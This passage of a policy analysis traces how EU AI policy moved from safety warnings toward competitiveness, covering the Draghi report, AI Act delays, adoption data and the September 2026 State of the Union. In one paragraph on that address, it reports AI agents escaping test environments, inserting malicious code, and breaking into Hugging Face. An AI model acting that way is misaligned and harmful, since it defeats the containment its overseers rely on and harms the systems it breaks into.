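- **Safety components.** A narrower definition leaves out AI that only assists users or improves efficiency, so fewer systems will count as high-risk.
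- **Staff training.** Companies must support their employees' understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a "sufficient level" of it.

The first two changes deal with the kind of overlap the Bertelsmann study identified, and they may matter more to manufacturers than the new dates.

The omnibus also made the Act stricter in one place. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans "nudifier" applications, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Parliament, not the Commission, proposed the ban. The omnibus also lets the companies behind any AI system, not just high-risk ones, process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The Commission had wanted to relax the condition that this must be strictly necessary, but the Parliament and the member states kept it.

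The changes that Lewis Silkin lists do not affect the safety duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to EPRS. The first round of simplification therefore left in place the computing threshold that Draghi complained about in 2024, but postponed rules for hiring software and exam systems by 16 months.

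### How much of Draghi's agenda has the EU carried out?

By September 2026, competitiveness came first among the Commission's priorities in announcements, proposals and adopted texts, according to EPRS (2026). Several organisations have tried to measure how much of Draghi's report this activity has implemented, but they count different things, so their results are hard to compare.

The European Policy Innovation Council (EPIC), a Brussels think tank, produced the best-known early figure. It found that the EU had implemented 11.2% of Draghi's ideas after one year, according to The Irish Times' *EU economy falls behind global rivals due to 'complacency', warns Mario Draghi* (2025). Nestoras's *The 11% that shook Brussels* (2025) gives the total as 383 recommendations. Díez Catalán's *The Draghi report, two years on*, a Bank of Spain article, uses newer EPIC data to show that by July 2026 the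 EU had fully implemented 16% of the measures in the areas EPIC follows and partly implemented 26%. Another 42% were under way, meaning they had political backing but no binding rule or working programme yet.

*Implementing the Draghi Report* (2026), by the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, is more favourable. Its researchers used an AI tool to extract 567 recommendations from Part B and compared each one with what the EU and its members had done by 1 May 2026. They gave partial credit, weighted legally difficult measures more heavily, and put implementation at 30%. That is roughly on schedule, because Draghi allowed an average of 33 months for implementation. They expect 60% by the end of 2027. But the Commission achieved two-thirds of the progress alone, often through strategies and guidelines. Only 3% of the more substantial reforms were complete, and most of those were in defence.

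Institut Montaigne measured legal progress, not results. If Draghi recommended a fund, the researchers marked the recommendation as done once legislators had adopted the fund, whatever its size and whether or not it had invested anything. This makes a big difference for AI, because so many of the measures are strategies or investment targets.

The Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI), which promotes research on breakthrough technologies, tried to count only execution. Vasques reports in *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows* that JEDI's September 2026 score was 26% overall, with none of 30 key policies complete. JEDI gave "defence, space and AI" a joint score of 25%, from which little can be learned about AI because defence has moved much faster than most areas. In EPIC's data, the share of defence measures at least partly implemented rose from 22% to 53% between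 September 2025 and July 2026. Díez Catalán attributes this rise to doubts about American support for European security, and names digitalisation as an area where the agenda is losing momentum.

### More companies use AI

AI use has grown faster than these scores might suggest. In late 2024, Virkkunen told the Parliament that 8% of European businesses used AI, as PYMNTS reported. In January 2025, von der Leyen gave the newer figure of 13.5%. The Brussels Times' *EU's edge in AI clouded by gaps in tech and talent* reports that the share reached nearly 20% in 2025, up 48% in one year, according to the Commission's annual digital review, published in June 2026.

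The EU's target is for 75% of companies to use AI by 2030. To reach it, the share would have to grow by about 30% a year, which is slower than it grew in 2025. The target looks harder in percentage points, because the share would have to rise by about 11 points a year and rose by only about 6.5 in 2025. The companies that have not yet adopted AI are also likely to be smaller and less able to afford it.

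Little of the rise in AI adoption can be due to the Compass. The Commission did not adopt Apply AI until October 2025, and the Cloud and AI Development Act was still a proposal in mid-2026. Better and cheaper AI tools, many of them American, are a more likely cause. The figures also don't suggest that the AI Act kept companies from using AI, since adoption rose by almost half in 2025, when the Act's first rules began to apply. The European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) also put public support for careful regulation of AI at 80%.

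## Did the Draghi report cause the change, and did the change last?

The finished Draghi report cannot have caused von der Leyen's shift on AI, because she had already made it in July 2024, almost eight weeks before the report came out. But Draghi had been working for her since the previous autumn, so he may have influenced her earlier. In her July guidelines she said she would draw on his report, and at its launch in September she said his work had already informed the guidelines. She did not say which ideas came from him, and she had good reason to share credit with him because most European governments respected him.

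### What Draghi could have contributed before July 2024

The best public evidence of early influence is a speech Draghi gave on 16 April 2024 at La Hulpe, near Brussels. He called for radical change in the EU and warned that it was investing less than the US and China in advanced technology. He also suggested letting AI start-ups use Europe's public supercomputers and reinvesting what they paid for access.

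Von der Leyen had three months to absorb this before she presented her programme. But she had already announced supercomputer access for start-ups in September 2023, so on that point Draghi was probably building on her policy. He added the idea of payment in return for access, which does not appear in her guidelines.

Von der Leyen was also cutting red tape before Draghi reported. In a video message to an Italian conference in late 2023 (*Speech by President von der Leyen*), she said Europe had to make it easier to do business and to embrace new technologies, including AI. By then the EU had committed to cutting companies' reporting obligations by at least 25%, the same figure she used for all companies when she presented the Compass.

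In her *Opening keynote speech by President von der Leyen* (2025), at the conference on the report's first anniversary, von der Leyen described recruiting Draghi. She said his one condition was that the report make a real difference, and that he wanted a roadmap rather than another academic paper. This, she said, was exactly what she had been looking for. If so, she already wanted a programme of economic reform in 2023, and the report was partly a result of her priorities.

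### Where the ideas came from

| Idea | Who put it forward, and when |
|---|---|
| 25% cut in reporting obligations | The Commission, 2023 |
| Supercomputer access for AI start-ups | Von der Leyen, September 2023 |
| AI Factories | The Commission, January 2024 |
| Apply AI Strategy | Von der Leyen, July 2024 |
| AI research council modelled on CERN | Von der Leyen, July 2024; the EPP Group, undated |
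| AI plan for ten named industries | Draghi, September 2024 |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | Draghi, September 2024 |
| Pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules | Company heads, July 2025; Draghi, September 2025 |

The Cloud and AI Development Act is the clearest case of Draghi's influence. It was not in the July guidelines, and von der Leyen credited him when she adopted it. Her Apply AI Strategy also seems to have taken its list of industries from his report.

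Draghi had much less success with his complaint about the AI Act's computing threshold, which is still in place. Von der Leyen seems to have taken from Draghi what fitted a direction she had already chosen. He also gave her an authority to cite, and she was still citing him in her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026), where she called her economic plan "the logic of the Draghi and Letta reports".

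### Other possible causes

The 2024 European Parliament election may have contributed to the change. Von der Leyen wrote her programme just after voters had strengthened the right, when she needed votes in the Parliament, and her party, the EPP, had made competitiveness a priority. But AI was not among the party's ten priorities, so the election explains the general turn towards business better than it explains what she said about AI.

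**National governments.** In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They lost most of that argument in the negotiations on the AI Act. On 27 June 2024 the heads of the EU's governments adopted a strategic agenda for the next five years, with a prosperous and competitive Europe as one of its three themes. They listed AI among the technologies in which Europe should build its own capacity. At the same meeting they nominated von der Leyen for a second term, and she published her guidelines three weeks later. The governments are the strongest candidate for the cause of her shift when timing, content and power over her are taken together, though Draghi may have influenced them too.

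The companies behind the Antwerp Declaration did not mention AI, so their lobbying can explain the emphasis on competitiveness but not the place of AI in it. Lobbying better explains the later changes to the AI Act. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, who argues that the Commission "has teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". The company heads asked for a two-year pause four months before the Commission proposed a delay, which supports his argument. But the technical standards were late, so the Commission might have proposed a delay anyway.

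**American pressure.** At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. His speech cannot have caused von der Leyen's guidelines or the Compass, which came out seven months and two weeks earlier, respectively. The Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI the same day, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. But it did so in its yearly work programme, which takes weeks to prepare.

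The US may have had more influence on the Digital Omnibus, but American pressure was probably not the main cause. If it had been, the Commission would probably have started with the rules for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies. Instead, it delayed the high-risk rules, which European manufacturers had complained about.

**Chinese progress.** DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised the industry with a cheap and capable reasoning model on 20 January 2025. This was six months after the guidelines, too late to influence them, and only nine days before the Compass. Competition with China was already a worry in 2024, but more for industry as a whole than for AI. Von der Leyen still described it that way in her 2026 address, citing a trade deficit of €1 billion a day and Europe's dependence on Chinese raw materials.

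Governments and the election therefore probably did more than Draghi to cause the shift. Without him, von der Leyen would most likely have produced a similar AI programme, but without the Cloud and AI Development Act and with less about particular industries.

### Did she change her mind about the danger?

Von der Leyen stopped talking about extinction after 2023, but she did not come to think that AI would be weak or slow to develop. In Paris, she said that some people expected models to approach human reasoning "within a year's time" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). She then said that past summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety and that the Paris summit was about action.

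She went further on 20 May in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). When the EU negotiated its current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and "[n]ow we expect this to happen already next year". In February she had attributed the forecast to others, but in May she said "we". A post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, was titled *President of European Commission expects human level AI*. The title slightly overstates her claim, because a system can approach human reasoning without reaching it.

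She used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time and had committed about 90% of the current budget in advance. She wanted the next one to respond faster to new technology and to floods and other disasters. The forecast could also have supported a different argument, in line with the 2023 extinction statement, that if human-level AI might be a year away, little time is left to make it safe. Von der Leyen did not make that argument in 2025, even though her timetable for human-level AI was now much shorter than the one the EU had used for its budget.

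The law is better evidence of her views than her silence is. The Commission could have used the Digital Omnibus to weaken the safety duties for general-purpose models, but it left them unchanged. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to enforce them. It can demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and make them restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

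The Commission's decision to leave these rules alone is only limited evidence of von der Leyen's views, because it was the easy choice. The rules were only a few months old when the Commission proposed the omnibus, and most of the leading developers had already signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Still, if she had decided that the extinction warning was mistaken, she would have had little reason to keep the one part of the Act that deals with it, so she seems to have changed her emphasis more than her views.

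### The September 2026 address

In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen still put the economy first, calling it "our number one priority", and claimed that the Commission's 12 omnibus proposals were saving companies and others around €17 billion a year. But she spoke about the dangers of AI more directly than at any time since 2023.

Soares and Jahangir give the fullest account of the passage. Von der Leyen said the danger from models that improve themselves was increasing, and she expected AI to make hacking possible on an unprecedented scale. She mentioned recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments and inserting malicious code. Developers had also raised concerns after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. She said the heads of the most advanced companies were telling governments to slow down on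 "self-recursive models", by which she meant models that help to build their own successors, and added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

Von der Leyen then made her main announcement, that she would invite "the main frontier labs" to discuss how Europe could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). "Frontier" means the most capable models at any given time. Soares and Jahangir took the invitation to be for American labs, but von der Leyen did not name any companies or give a date.

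*Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the phrase "pace the frontier", then four days old, to an essay of 12 September by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei asked competing labs to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. He also wanted the US government to exempt the labs from antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives labs a reason to build safely.

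Von der Leyen also promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on testing models, verification, early warning and AI security. She called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place". These statements brought back two of her three pillars from 2023, guardrails and international governance, but a group of partner countries replaced the global panel.

The rest of the passage was about using AI. She argued that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to "draw the greatest value from it". She promised initiatives for November in health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, according to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a list of quotes and initiatives from the speech. There she also linked AI's risks to its use: "Without addressing these risks, we will never be able to unlock AI's possibilities."

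In that sentence, safety is a condition for economic gain. In 2023 von der Leyen had presented the risk of extinction as a global priority in its own right. So the competitiveness agenda lasted, and in 2026 she addressed extreme risk within it.

Her economic goal had changed too. In July 2024 she wanted Europe to become "a global leader in AI innovation". By September 2026 she was content for others to lead at the frontier, which is closer to Draghi's idea of AI for particular industries. But in a longer progress report for the same occasion, also called *State of the Union 2026* (European Commission, 2026), her officials still wrote of ensuring that Europe "can lead in the industries of tomorrow", with AI first among them. The gigafactories, meant for training very large models, also fit the old goal better than the new one.

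In both 2023 and 2026, von der Leyen justified her concern by citing what AI developers had said. This may help explain the gap between the two speeches, since in 2025 the loudest industry voices in Brussels were asking for delays and lighter rules.

### Can the EU slow the frontier?

Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that some members of the Parliament doubted the EU could do much, because most leading developers are outside Europe. Their location matters less than it seems, since the AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The larger difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. A lab that uses a new model only for its own research, where the model would help to build its successor, largely escapes the rules.

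The EU would also need Washington's help. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) notes that President Donald Trump had shown little interest in the technology chiefs' warnings. Soares and Jahangir report that American officials and some executives feared a slowdown would give China an advantage.

One practical way for the Commission to support pacing on its own would be to tell the labs what kinds of cooperation on safety it would accept under competition law. Like American antitrust law, the EU treaties restrict agreements between competitors to limit technical development, and the Commission enforces those treaties. The Commission did not include such guidance in its list of initiatives, nor did it list any new use of its enforcement powers.

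Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, welcomed how direct von der Leyen had been. But he told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines", independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a credible plan for a system that nobody could show to be under human control. This criticism is hard to answer, because a meeting can help companies that already want to slow down but gives the others no reason to join them.

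Cori Crider, director of the Future of Tech Institute, objected that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". She also thought Europe was behaving as if it could advance only through the large technology companies, while saying that it needed its own infrastructure. The idea is not wrong just because it came from Amodei, and he was asking for limits on his own company as well as on others. But if the Commission lets the labs define pacing, it will have trouble judging whether they are doing it.

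Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, questioned how far Europe could rely on other people's models. She argued that Europe needs enough technical depth to keep an advantage in applying AI, though it does not have to lead in building the largest models, and that expertise at the frontier accumulates over time. Europe also needs people who understand the most advanced systems in order to test them, she said. The rapid rise in AI use among European companies in 2025 partly supports von der Leyen's position, since it shows that companies can adopt AI without a European frontier model, but it does not show that Europe will gain more from AI than the countries that sell it.

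### Twelve to eighteen months

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI and a former co-chief executive of the software company SAP, gave von der Leyen his recommendations. According to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), he had planned an ordinary report for March 2027 but decided that AI was moving too fast to wait, so he delivered a shorter "blueprint" instead.

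Snabe thinks Europe is far behind the US and China in developing AI but can still gain a lot from using it. He gave Europe 12 to 18 months to build momentum and direction in industrial AI, so that it could be among the leaders in developing and using this technology responsibly. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) presented this more broadly, as a deadline for catching up. Snabe did not say that Europe could match the best American models by 2028.

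Snabe called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, and picked six sectors, including health and transport, for using AI in the physical world. He also wanted a European chip design company, and European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity. So he shares von der Leyen's view that Europe can gain most from applying AI, but he also wants Europe to build some of its own models.

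Within eleven weeks, von der Leyen offered to help slow AI down and received advice to speed it up. EU leaders discussed both in mid-November, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). The two aims are compatible if frontier labs slow down while hospitals and factories adopt existing AI. Slowing the frontier labs would also give European companies more time to catch up, which makes it a convenient policy for Europe. The aims could still conflict over rules, because faster certification leaves less time to check whether a system is safe.

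Snabe's most ambitious target is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030. Europe would have to triple its capacity even if the rest of the world built nothing. If the world's capacity doubled every year for four years, Europe would need about 48 times its current capacity. The Cloud and AI Development Act aims only to triple the EU's capacity, which would leave Europe's share below 5% if the world's capacity also tripled.
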